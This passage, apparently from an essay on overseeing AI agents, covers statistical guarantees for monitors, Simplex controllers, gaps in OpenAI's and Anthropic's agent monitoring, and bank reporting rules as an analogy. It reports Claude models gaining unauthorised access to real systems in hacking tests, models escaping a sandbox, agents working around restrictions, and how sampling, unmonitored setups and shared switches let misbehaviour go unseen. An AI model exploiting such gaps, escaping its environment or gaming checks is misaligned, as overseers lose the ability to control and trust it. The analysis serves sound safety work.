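To show with 95% confidence that a single rule keeps the error rate below 5%, 59 released answers without an error would be enough, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. Testing many rules on the same answers raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck, so Cho and Sun apply a stricter standard. On questions about financial reports, the share of answers the system could release rose from 2.5% to 24% as expert judgments accumulated. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, but experts still had to handle three-quarters of the questions.

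Other monitors judge a whole run instead of a single action. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns simple rules from past runs, for example that an agent is in trouble if it repeats an action and the tool fails again. Each time a rule applies, evidence against the run builds up, and the monitor intervenes once the evidence passes a threshold. In a test on software repairs with a small language model, the monitor cut the text that the model processed by 34%, but it also interrupted 13.6% of the runs that needed no intervention. Chen and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, but the proofs assume that future runs that need intervention resemble past runs that needed it, and that future runs that don't need it resemble past runs that didn't.

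### Rare cases that an average hides

A guarantee about the average error rate can hold even when the check fails on every case of one kind. If 5% of the firm's invoices come from abroad, a check that is wrong about every foreign invoice but no others has an error rate of 5%, which is within a 10% allowance.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, found this problem within single tool calls. A payment contains several fields, such as an account number and a message to the recipient, and an attacker does far more damage by changing the account number than by changing the message. If one kind of field makes up a share p of all fields, an overall error limit of α guarantees only that the error rate for that kind is at most α / p. In their data, destination fields, which determine where an action goes, made up about 12% of the total, so an overall limit of 1% could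 allow errors in about 8% of them. In one test with an overall limit of 10%, the measured error rate was 2.9%, but the check had let through every destination field that an attacker had changed.

Their remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of field. This requires enough examples of each, but passwords and other credentials were rare. They had only about 91 such fields across six language models, enough to support a limit of about 3%. A limit of 1% with 95% confidence would have needed about 300.

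### When new cases stop resembling the old ones

The argument about the 100 sorted scores assumes exchangeability, which means that the old and new cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. This assumption fails if the firm starts buying from a new country or the agent gets a new tool. Rahman and colleagues show that the error rate can then rise by as much as the distance between the old and new distributions of cases, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. With a distance of 0.05, a limit of 1% becomes 6%. The firm can restore the guarantee by labelling new cases and recalibrating, but it first has to notice that the cases have changed.

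A change to the model's instructions can have a similar effect. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions from the British parliament by topic, using eight configurations that differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples. Accuracy was almost the same in all eight, between 68% and 70%. But a rule that flags every answer with a score below 0.99 would have sent 0.9% of the answers to a person in one configuration and 41% in another. In some configurations, the software could take the score from a point before the model's final answer. A threshold is therefore valid only for the exact setup that produced the calibration scores. According to *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026), even sampling a fixed number of answers during calibration and a varying number in use breaks exchangeability.

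An agent's actions also affect which cases it meets next. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that reliable confidence at each step doesn't guarantee reliable confidence in the whole run. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of success, the whole run could succeed anywhere from 50% to 99% of the time, depending on whether the errors occur in different runs or the same ones. Independent errors would give about 61%, but Lin and colleagues found that errors in real runs were linked. KnowNo avoids this problem by calibrating on whole tasks, so a firm that wants a guarantee for 50-step tasks must collect and label 50-step examples.

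Some methods try to avoid assuming exchangeability by adjusting the threshold as results come in. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a method that updates the threshold after feedback on each outcome. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a related theory that controls long-run risk without assumptions about how the cases are distributed. Controlling the long-run average still allows a burst of errors after a sudden change. Adjusting after each outcome also requires someone to find out whether each action was harmful, including those the check let through. If the firm never discovers that it paid a forged invoice, the software will record the payment as a success.

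The guarantee fails against a system that adapts to the check. An agent that learns which wording gets high scores can use that wording for harmful actions too, and its future cases then no longer resemble the calibration set. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that a finite test cannot rule out a system that behaves well until it is approved and then changes. The theorems about the Airlock and seL4, by contrast, also hold for malicious programs, as long as their assumptions hold.

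### Ten million actions

Even if every assumption holds, a small error rate can mean many errors. A check that misses 1% of ten million harmful or doubtful actions lets through 100,000 of them.

Testing can establish a lower rate, but the number of tests grows quickly. If the true miss rate is p, a check passes n independent tests on harmful actions without a miss with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

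(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

| Harmful test cases, all caught | Miss rate not ruled out | Misses this would allow in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

A single miss during testing raises these limits. The tests also have to be independent, so 300 versions of the same forged invoice don't count as 300 tests. For rare kinds of harm, there may not be 300 real examples to test on.

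Conformal prediction has a similar limit. With 99 calibration cases, the smallest usable allowance is 1%, and the threshold is then the highest of the 99 scores. For any smaller allowance, k would be 100, but there is no hundredth score, so KnowNo would have to keep every option and always ask for help. An allowance of one in a million requires at least 999,999 labelled cases. By contrast, a proof that no payment can bypass the check holds for any number of payments.

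### Fewer misses, more questions

Any check that scores actions can miss fewer harmful ones by flagging more actions. How many more it has to flag depends on how well the score separates harmful actions from harmless ones. *Seeing with Partial Certainty* (2025) tested robots that identify rooms from descriptions. Without help, they were right about 12% of the time. One method asked for help in 15% of cases and raised accuracy to about 19%, and another reached 100% by asking every time.

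Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, measured the same trade-off on 125 actions of a coding agent, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. A language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. A threshold low enough to catch every dangerous action also flagged nearly 100% of the safe ones. Turan alone labelled the actions, and three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately about them, so some of the misses may reflect differences of opinion about what is dangerous. Ordinary work would also include more easy cases, but no threshold could have made this score useful for the hard ones.

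A more cautious threshold can stop agents from doing a lot of useful work. Without a defence, the agents that Rahman and colleagues studied completed 35% of their tasks. With separate thresholds for each kind of field, no attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 10% of tasks if the software rejected every flagged call. Replacing suspicious values with trusted ones where possible raised this to 25%. These figures are estimates from recorded runs, in which the agents had no chance to try another approach.

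The clerk has to review every action the check flags. If the firm's agent took 2,000 harmless actions a day and the check raised false alarms as often as CORA did on MobileRisk, the clerk would get about 1,080 unnecessary flags, or nine hours of work at thirty seconds each. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who check only the riskiest-looking outputs as the queue grows. Turan simulated a reviewer who is reliable for 25 reviews and then tires. Flagging 64% of the 125 actions let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while flagging all of them let through 57%. The simulation assumes fatigue rather than measuring it, but Anthropic's paid testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Lowering ε in KnowNo therefore strengthens the stated guarantee but makes its assumption about the person less realistic.

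### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers who let learned software control machines can sometimes get a guarantee that doesn't depend on the software's error rate. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design originally developed for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. The design combines a high-performance but unverified controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

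Imagine an aircraft flown by a learned controller that saves fuel, with a simple backup that can only level the wings and climb. Suppose engineers have proved that the backup can avoid the ground from every combination of height, speed and angle in a set R. The monitor applies one rule:

*if the next state might lie outside R, the backup takes over now*

The aircraft starts in R. While the learned controller flies, every possible next state is also in R, and if the monitor switches, the backup takes over in a state where it is known to work. So the aircraft avoids the ground even if the learned controller is wrong every time. The controller's mistakes affect only how often the backup flies. The monitor can return control to the learned controller once the aircraft is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes for a mobile robot.

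This proof also assumes that the sensors work, the monitor reacts in time, and the model of the aircraft includes every state that could come next. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the learned controller has only as much freedom as the proven region allows. If the backup could also recover from many states outside R but engineers haven't proved it, the monitor will sometimes switch to the backup unnecessarily. The backup should also be a different kind of controller from the learned one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that learned components tend to share faults, so a second copy might fail at the same moment.

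*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for machines whose learned parts are too complex to verify completely. Few office tasks meet its conditions. The firm's payments come closest, because a short program can compare an account number with the purchase order, and holding the payment is a safe fallback for a few days. After that, the supplier may stop delivering. For emails, no simple rule can tell whether a message is misleading or reveals something confidential, so the monitor would have to be a trained model, with only a statistical guarantee. A backup also cannot undo an email once the recipient has read it.

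## Gaps in monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic use language models to monitor the agents that work inside their own companies, so both depend on checks that sometimes make mistakes. But in most of the monitoring failures that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, no check was running. Companies may find these gaps more easily than actions that a check wrongly passed, because an engineer can discover a gap by reading a configuration file, while a wrongly passed action looks harmless until somebody examines it again.

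### What OpenAI's 99.9% is a share of

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, the work that coding agents do for its own staff. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed the agents' runs afterward. It had access to everything an agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. OpenAI said that agents sometimes worked around restrictions to finish a task, but that it had found no real case of sabotage or scheming.

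Less than 0.1% of the traffic was unmonitored. It came mainly from custom or local setups, such as an agent that an engineer runs on a laptop with custom software. OpenAI said it was working to close this gap.

A share of traffic can be measured in runs, actions or tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), and the results can differ widely. Suppose the firm with the invoice-paying agent runs it 1,000 times in a week. The monitor reads the 999 runs that take place on the firm's server, each using 10,000 tokens. An engineer does the remaining run on a laptop to clear a backlog. That run uses 2.5 million tokens and makes all 40 of the week's changes to suppliers' account numbers.

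| Measure | Monitored | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 999 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Tokens | 9.99 million | 12.49 million | 80.0% |
| Changes to account numbers | 0 | 40 | 0% |

The firm could truthfully publish any of these percentages, but a fraudster would care only about the last.

OpenAI's figure also covers only internal coding traffic, so it excludes customers' agents and any tests or training runs that the company doesn't count as coding.

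Even a well-chosen percentage reveals the share of harmful actions that the monitor reads only if harmful actions are equally common in the monitored and unmonitored traffic. Let u be the unmonitored share, and suppose harmful actions are k times as frequent there as elsewhere. The share of harmful actions that the monitor never reads is then

ku / (1 − u + ku)

With u = 0.001, this is 0.1% if k = 1, about 9% if k = 100, and about 50% if k = 1,000. Nobody outside OpenAI knows k, but there is some reason to expect it to be above 1. People often build a custom setup because the standard one doesn't allow what they want an agent to do, so a custom setup may have wider permissions and fewer of the usual safeguards.

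At OpenAI, several models, including older ones, read each run. This should reduce misses, and it partly addresses the concern that a model might not report misbehaviour by a copy of itself. Using several monitors doesn't raise coverage if they all read the same runs.

OpenAI also compared the monitor's flags with employees' reports, and found that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, as well as other cases. Because employees found no cases that the monitor had missed, the capture-recapture formula that Theodoro used would give an estimate of zero cases missed by both. But that estimate assumes that employees are as likely to notice the cases the monitor misses as the cases it catches. They probably notice blatant misbehaviour most often, which a model also catches most easily. Their reports would be more valuable for the local setups, where an employee may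 be the only witness.

From 21 July to 11 August, two outsiders worked inside OpenAI to examine its monitoring of internal AI agents. One was from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' safety measures, and the other was from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They could read OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), they found several new vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI told METR that it had since patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim. OpenAI was expanding the monitoring at the time, and METR did not establish how much the expanded system covers.

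### One setting turned off the filter and its log

Anthropic's blocking classifiers are trained models meant to stop people from using Claude to help build a biological weapon. The company released its first models with this protection in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not check any exchanges on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms without the classifiers and produced roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors' screening would not have kept out even fairly unsophisticated attackers.

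The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging for these 133 million exchanges, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

Engineers often rely on a log to reveal that a check has failed. How much protection this gives depends on whether the two can fail for the same reason:

P(check off and log off) = P(check off) × P(log off, given that the check is off)

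If the check is off on one route in a hundred and the log fails independently at the same rate, both are off on one route in 10,000. But if a single setting controls both, the log is off whenever the check is, so both are off on one route in a hundred. The log then provides no protection against that setting being off, however reliable it is otherwise.

A shared setting also makes any coverage figure that the company calculates from the classifiers' own log unreliable. If the classifiers had examined a hypothetical 900 million exchanges on other routes over the same months, the log would contain only those exchanges and give a coverage of 100%. The true figure would be 900 million out of 1,033 million, or about 87%. The log would give 100% however many exchanges the classifiers had examined.

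A company could find such a gap by counting messages somewhere the setting doesn't affect. For example, the servers that pass contractors' messages to the model could count them, and a program could compare that total with the number of classifier verdicts. In this case it would have found 133 million messages and no verdicts. The Internet Computer team's rule for silent machines worked on a similar principle. Alternatively, the company could send a test message through every route once a day, using a harmless message that the classifiers always block. Either method could have exposed the gap within days, without any improvement to the classifiers.

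Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could examine the traffic later. It had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people test a model by deliberately trying to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

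That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weakest for the red-teaming transcripts. If 34 of the 378 had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would have included none of them about 5% of the time. Misuse would also be hard to recognise there, because a malicious contractor would have been sending the kind of messages the job required. Anthropic concedes in a footnote to its report that such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. The result also depends on how many harmful messages Sonnet 5 missed.

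### The corrected rating and the chance of other gaps

Anthropic disclosed all this in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. Its previous report, in February, had rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low while the gap was still open. Anthropic now says the February rating should have been low rather than very low, and explains that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

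The February assessment was therefore incomplete in scope, in addition to having a faulty setting. Like PeX's search of Linux, it could not find gaps in anything that was not on its list.

Anthropic also inferred from the discovery an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A simple calculation supports this. If new gaps open at an average rate of λ a month and stay open for an average of L months, an average of λ × L are open at any moment. With one new gap a year, each lasting eleven months, an average of about 0.9 undiscovered gaps (11/12) would be open at any moment. One known case is too little evidence to estimate either the rate or the duration, but the eleven months suggest that the company's routine controls were slow to detect this fault and may be slow to detect others like it.

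The same platforms had another failure, which Anthropic learned about only when an outsider tipped it off in April 2026. The company confirmed that a few contractors had obtained an API key, a code that gives software access to a model, and were using models outside their assigned work. The access had been open for several weeks. For about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

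Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will look for the same gaps. The Next Web points out that no rival has released a comparable account of its own safeguards. The number of known gaps at each company is therefore a poor basis for comparison, since a company that searches or publishes less will appear to have fewer.

### Test runs outside the monitoring

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed environment during a test. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.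 One outside partner had built all of these tests.

As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that protect Anthropic's public products, because these would have interfered with measuring what the models could do. Without them, the test environment became part of the trusted base. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it was relying largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration.

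The missing safeguards would probably have worked. Anthropic later tested them on the three incidents it studied in depth. The classifiers from its model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those from its coding agent's auto mode would have blocked two.

Anthropic also monitored its tests less thoroughly than its internal coding agents. It monitored some high-risk tests, a few of them in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward, as it acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

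Sampling is a good way to estimate how often something common happens, but a poor way to find something rare. The four incidents consisted of seven runs in total. If a company draws a share s of all its transcripts at random, the chance that the sample contains none of the seven is

(1 − s)⁷

A 1% sample of transcripts would miss all seven about 93% of the time, and a 10% sample would miss them all about 48% of the time. The company would have to read about 35% of its transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the seven, and the reviewer would still have to recognise what had happened.

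### A search that left out some of the transcripts

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many records and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. It reported three incidents on 30 July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found another set with internet access that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

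The company then searched far more widely, including in other kinds of tests, in training environments and in the logs of subagents (helpers that an agent starts to do parts of its task).

| Search | Transcripts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July, by an AI agent | About 141,000 | Three incidents |
| August, the set missed in July | Number not published | A fourth incident |
| Wider search, automatic scan | About 481 million | 9.2 million selected for review |
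| Wider search, review by Claude | 9.2 million | The same four incidents and none as severe |

The July search failed because its collection of transcripts was incomplete. However well the agent judged the transcripts it read, it could not have found an incident in one it never received. The missing set was discovered when staff had to prepare the records for an outside investigator. To interpret the figure of 141,000, a reader would need to know which models, tests and dates it covered, and how anyone had established that the list was complete.

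The wider search also depended on its first stage. That stage scanned for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed on about 1.9% of the transcripts. Claude never reviewed the rest. The filter seems sensible, since an agent that attacks a system on the internet will usually leave an address in its commands. However, the scan could have missed a transcript if the record of those commands was missing or damaged.

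Finding the four known incidents again was a useful but small test of the whole procedure. A procedure that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The four were also alike, because they came from tests by the same partner, and the people who designed the search already knew about them. A stronger test would hide a larger number of varied artificial incidents among the records and have someone else run the search.

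Trained reviewers also miss problems. A new after-the-fact monitor would have failed to flag one of the incidents because it accepted the model's mistaken claim that its environment was simulated.

If the wider search was reasonably reliable, it gives some evidence that harmful actions can be very unevenly distributed. All the serious cases it found in 481 million transcripts came from one partner's tests, run in environments Anthropic did not control. In tests inside Anthropic's own sandbox software, the company's monitors found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources. They did find configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. A coverage figure that counted every transcript equally would have given the partner's few tests almost no weight.

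### How much of their own agents' work Anthropic's monitors read

An appendix to the *Risk Report* covers how Anthropic monitors Claude inside the company. It distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which examines runs afterwards, from interventions that can block an action, such as sandboxes, classifiers and code reviews. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that about half of the tokens from agents reach the monitor and that people read about 50 trajectories, or records of an agent's run, each week. In one incident, Anthropic had no monitoring record to check.

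OpenAI's 99.9% is a share of internal coding traffic and Anthropic's half is a share of agent tokens, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If an agent uses many tokens to read documents and few to make a payment, half the tokens could contain nearly all of its important actions, or hardly any.

Part of Anthropic's argument that the risk is low depends on this distribution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarises one of its claims as follows: to succeed even once at serious sabotage, a model would have to think about it so much that a monitor would catch it at least once. Suppose a model considers sabotage on n separate occasions, the monitor reads each with probability c, and it recognises what it reads with probability d. The chance of at least one detection is

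1 − (1 − cd)ⁿ

With c = 0.5, d = 0.9 and n = 10, this is about 99.7%, so partial coverage can catch a repeated pattern. But the formula assumes that each occasion has the same independent chance of reaching the monitor. If all ten occur in a kind of deployment that isn't monitored, the chance of detection is zero. To rely on this estimate, the company would need evidence that the monitored half resembles the other half in relevant ways.

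Mowshowitz objects that early signs of sabotage might look like the milder misbehaviour that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. He also doubts that the company would notice a serious problem, because it discovered the hacking incidents only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. That criticism is fair for the tests but less conclusive for internal coding agents, which Anthropic monitored more systematically.

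Detection after the fact also helps much less if the damage is permanent, so the *Risk Report* makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats. A monitor has many chances to find a reversible problem before it becomes a catastrophe, but if a model copies itself out of the company's control, the first detection may come too late.

### METR's review and a review by Claude

METR's assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, appeared on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's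 methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report led the reviewers to think that the monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Outsiders who rely on what the company publishes may therefore overestimate its monitoring coverage.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report, so they could not compare the report's description of the monitors with the monitors' records. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. METR made changes after the company commented, but they did not alter the conclusions.

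A second reviewer, an instance of Claude Mythos 5, had wider access but was less independent. Anthropic gave it the company's internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft report misrepresented or left out what the company knew. After 24 minutes, according to The Next Web, the model judged the section largely faithful but called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had removed an informative incident from the public version when a more general description could have stayed in. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. This review can't replace an outside audit, because the reviewer was one of the models under assessment. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, can request an external review of the report but had not done so when the report came out.

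METR will have more information for its investigation of the four hacking incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. Such access lets an outsider test whether the company's list of transcripts is complete, which nobody can do from a finished report.

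### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused its hacking tests of unreleased models and then added a real-time classifier. If a model aggressively probes the limits of its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and flags the action to a person. In Anthropic's own tests, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents.

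Anthropic built a similar classifier for the higher-risk environments in which it trains models, and most of that training had resumed by the end of August. Some environments remained paused until people could review them. The company also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal work by its most advanced agents, which leaves some of their work outside that monitoring.

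Anthropic has less control over tests run by other organisations. It has asked every partner that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default and to verify this before each evaluation. It has also asked them to use a continuous monitor that is given the limits of the exercise and, if the model crosses them, alerts a person and stops the run. These steps address the mistake behind the four incidents, but Anthropic depends on the partners to carry them out. A signed record of each configuration check, sent to Anthropic before the model starts, would provide evidence that the partners had done so.

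More monitoring also produces more flags for people to judge. Anthropic had trouble with this in the spring of 2026, when it was automatically reviewing its training environments for faults that reward a model for cheating. New environments were arriving faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one flagged. Anthropic found that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training too long. The company froze changes for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

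The change that comes closest to complete mediation is still being built. Anthropic is adding controls to its internal inference system, the servers that run its models, to stop employees from accidentally starting agents with weaker protection. An agent may use custom software on an engineer's laptop, but if it runs on one of Anthropic's models, it has to call those servers to choose its next action. A control there could therefore apply to the kind of custom setups that accounted for most of OpenAI's unmonitored traffic.

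Such a control will need exceptions, for instance for tests that have to run without safeguards. The contractor gap began with an exception like this, a setting for internal use that was applied to the wrong traffic. Anthropic could let exceptions turn off blocking but not logging, and give each one an expiry date. If the contractors' exception had expired after 30 days, someone would have had to renew it about ten times before April 2026.

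## Legal duties to report: bank transactions and AI incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decide for themselves which of their agents' actions to monitor and what to publish about the results. Banks in the United States, by contrast, have had to report large cash transactions to the government since the 1970s, and they must also report transactions they have reason to think are criminal. An examiner can work out from a bank's records which cash transactions it should have reported. But no record lists the transactions that should have made the bank suspicious, so nobody can prove that it reported them all. The new laws on AI incidents mostly resemble the duty to report suspicious transactions.

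### A report triggered by an amount

A bank must file a currency transaction report when cash transactions by or for one person total more than $10,000 in a day. It must send the report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, within 15 calendar days. The duty covers deposits, withdrawals, currency exchanges and other cash payments, according to *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2021), a chapter of the manual for bank examiners from the FFIEC, a council of federal bank regulators.

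If a customer deposits $6,000 in cash at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, the bank has to add the two together and file a report. It totals cash paid in and cash paid out separately. The rule requires no judgment about whether the money looks suspicious, so a monitor such as MonPoly could test it.

An examiner can look for omissions by adding up the cash records and listing every total above $10,000 that has no matching report. FinCEN's *Sample MSB Examination Manual Workprogram* describes such a test for money services businesses, such as firms that transfer money or cash cheques. The examiner may sort the transaction database for a chosen period to check whether the business filed the required reports.

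A check for missing reports has to start from the transactions. Under FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting Examination and Testing Procedures*, examiners also sample filed reports and look for discrepancies between the bank's records of its reports and the government's database. This can reveal a report that was late, inaccurate or never reached FinCEN, but not a transaction for which nobody prepared a report. To find such transactions, examiners have to test the software that identifies reportable transactions, including whether it combines deposits made at different branches.

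Even this trigger isn't entirely mechanical, because the bank has to combine transactions only if it knows they are by or for the same person. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's audit office, found that banks and other filers were sometimes unsure how to apply this requirement. A customer can also avoid a report by depositing $9,000 a day for a week, much as the invoice-paying agent could split an invoice. This is called structuring, and it is the most obvious way to avoid the amount-based duty. Banks must report it as suspicious activity, which they have to identify using judgement.

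### A report triggered by suspicion

FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* sets out when a bank must file a suspicious activity report. The main trigger is a transaction, or several together, of at least $5,000 that the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" may involve a crime or an attempt to evade the reporting rules. A transaction also qualifies if it either has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation for it. The bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect.

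The 30 days start when a reviewer concludes that the transaction is suspicious, not when the bank's software flags it. FFIEC requires only that the review take a reasonable time. Suppose the software raises an alert on 1 March and a reviewer reaches that conclusion on 20 April. If 50 days counts as reasonable, the report is due on 20 May, 80 days after the alert. If the reviewer wrongly decides that the transaction is innocent, no deadline starts, so a check for late reports won't find the missing one.

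The FFIEC calls the decision to file a suspicious activity report "an inherently subjective judgment" and accepts that no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. Examiners focus on the bank's process. They should not criticize a bank that followed its procedures and decided not to file, unless the failure to file is significant or there is evidence of bad faith.

Bank examiners look for individual omissions. Under the FFIEC's test procedures, they follow an alert through the whole process, then select some customers and read two or three months of their statements. If they notice something unusual, they check whether the bank's monitoring system also detected it and ask managers for an explanation. This can reveal omissions but can't prove there are none, because the examiners read only a sample and, like the bank, have to judge what is suspicious.

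Examiners also sample decisions not to file. The manual tells banks to document these decisions, but joint guidance from the credit union regulator and others removed that expectation in October 2025. According to NCUA (2025), no rule requires a bank to record why it didn't file. Skipping the record saves work, but without it an examiner can't tell whether somebody reviewed a transaction and cleared it, perhaps wrongly, or nobody looked at it, which would be a gap in checking.

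Customers can't help find missing reports either. A bank may not tell anyone involved in a transaction that it has filed a report, and the absence of a report is also confidential. This secrecy prevents banks from warning criminals, but it also rules out the method PeerReview uses, in which the other party to an event holds evidence that a record is missing.

The yearly volumes come from FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

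| | Currency transaction report | Suspicious activity report |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than $10,000 in cash in a day | Usually $5,000 or more, with reason to suspect |
| Deadline | 15 days after the transaction | 30 days after the bank finds it suspicious, or 60 without a suspect |
| Test for omissions | Compare cash records with reports | Sample accounts and decisions not to file |
| Filed in fiscal year 2025 | 21.5 million | 4.8 million |

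### Defensive reports and unread ones

Banks have good reason to file a report when in doubt. Federal law protects them from civil liability for reporting a customer, even if the amount is below the threshold, while failing to report can be expensive. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025 for breaches of the wider law.

Suppose filing a report costs a bank c, and failing to report a transaction that later proves criminal costs it L. A bank that wants only to minimise its costs will file whenever the probability of a crime is greater than c / L. If filing costs $200 and an omission costs $1 million, this threshold is one in 5,000, so the bank would report a transaction even if it was 99.9% sure that the customer had done nothing wrong. These amounts are invented, but any large gap between the two costs has the same effect.

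There is less evidence about how often banks file defensive reports. In June 2026, lawmakers including Representative Warren Davidson wrote to FinCEN that compliance costs the financial sector an estimated $59 billion a year and that enforcement directs this effort into "liability mitigation", according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The letter was part of a campaign for looser rules, and it didn't measure how many reports are defensive. The number of suspicious activity reports rose by about 12% between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, which could reflect more caution, more fraud or both.

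GAO has better evidence on how many currency reports are read. It found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the roughly 167 million currency reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The $10,000 reporting threshold has not changed since 1972. If it had kept up with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and the number of reports would have been at least 90% lower in every year since 2014.

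The 5.4% figure leaves out a lot of use because some agencies copy the data into their own systems. In fiscal year 2025, these systems accounted for about 61 million of the 64 million searches of FinCEN's data. GAO obtained access records from several of these systems. Counting use of both FinCEN's system and their own, agencies opened less than 3% of the decade's reports during 2023. Nobody has published the combined figure for all ten years, but GAO concluded that most reports went unused.

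FinCEN agreed with GAO's recommendations, including one to reduce the number of unused reports, but it defends the system as a whole. In its survey of about 1,400 users, 91% found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime, though FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the findings. It also notes that 88.6% of the criminal investigations the tax authority opened in fiscal year 2025 had at least one report about the main subject. This doesn't show that the reports helped, because people who commit financial crimes often move enough money to trigger reports anyway.

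The share of investigations that began with a report is more informative. The IRS, the tax authority, puts it at 11.7%. FinCEN attributes 89.3% of those cases to suspicious activity reports and 9.2% to currency reports, or about 10.4% and 1.1% of all investigations. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that criticises the system, mistakenly treats the 9.2% as a share of all investigations. The correct figure of about 1.1% strengthens its case against currency reports.

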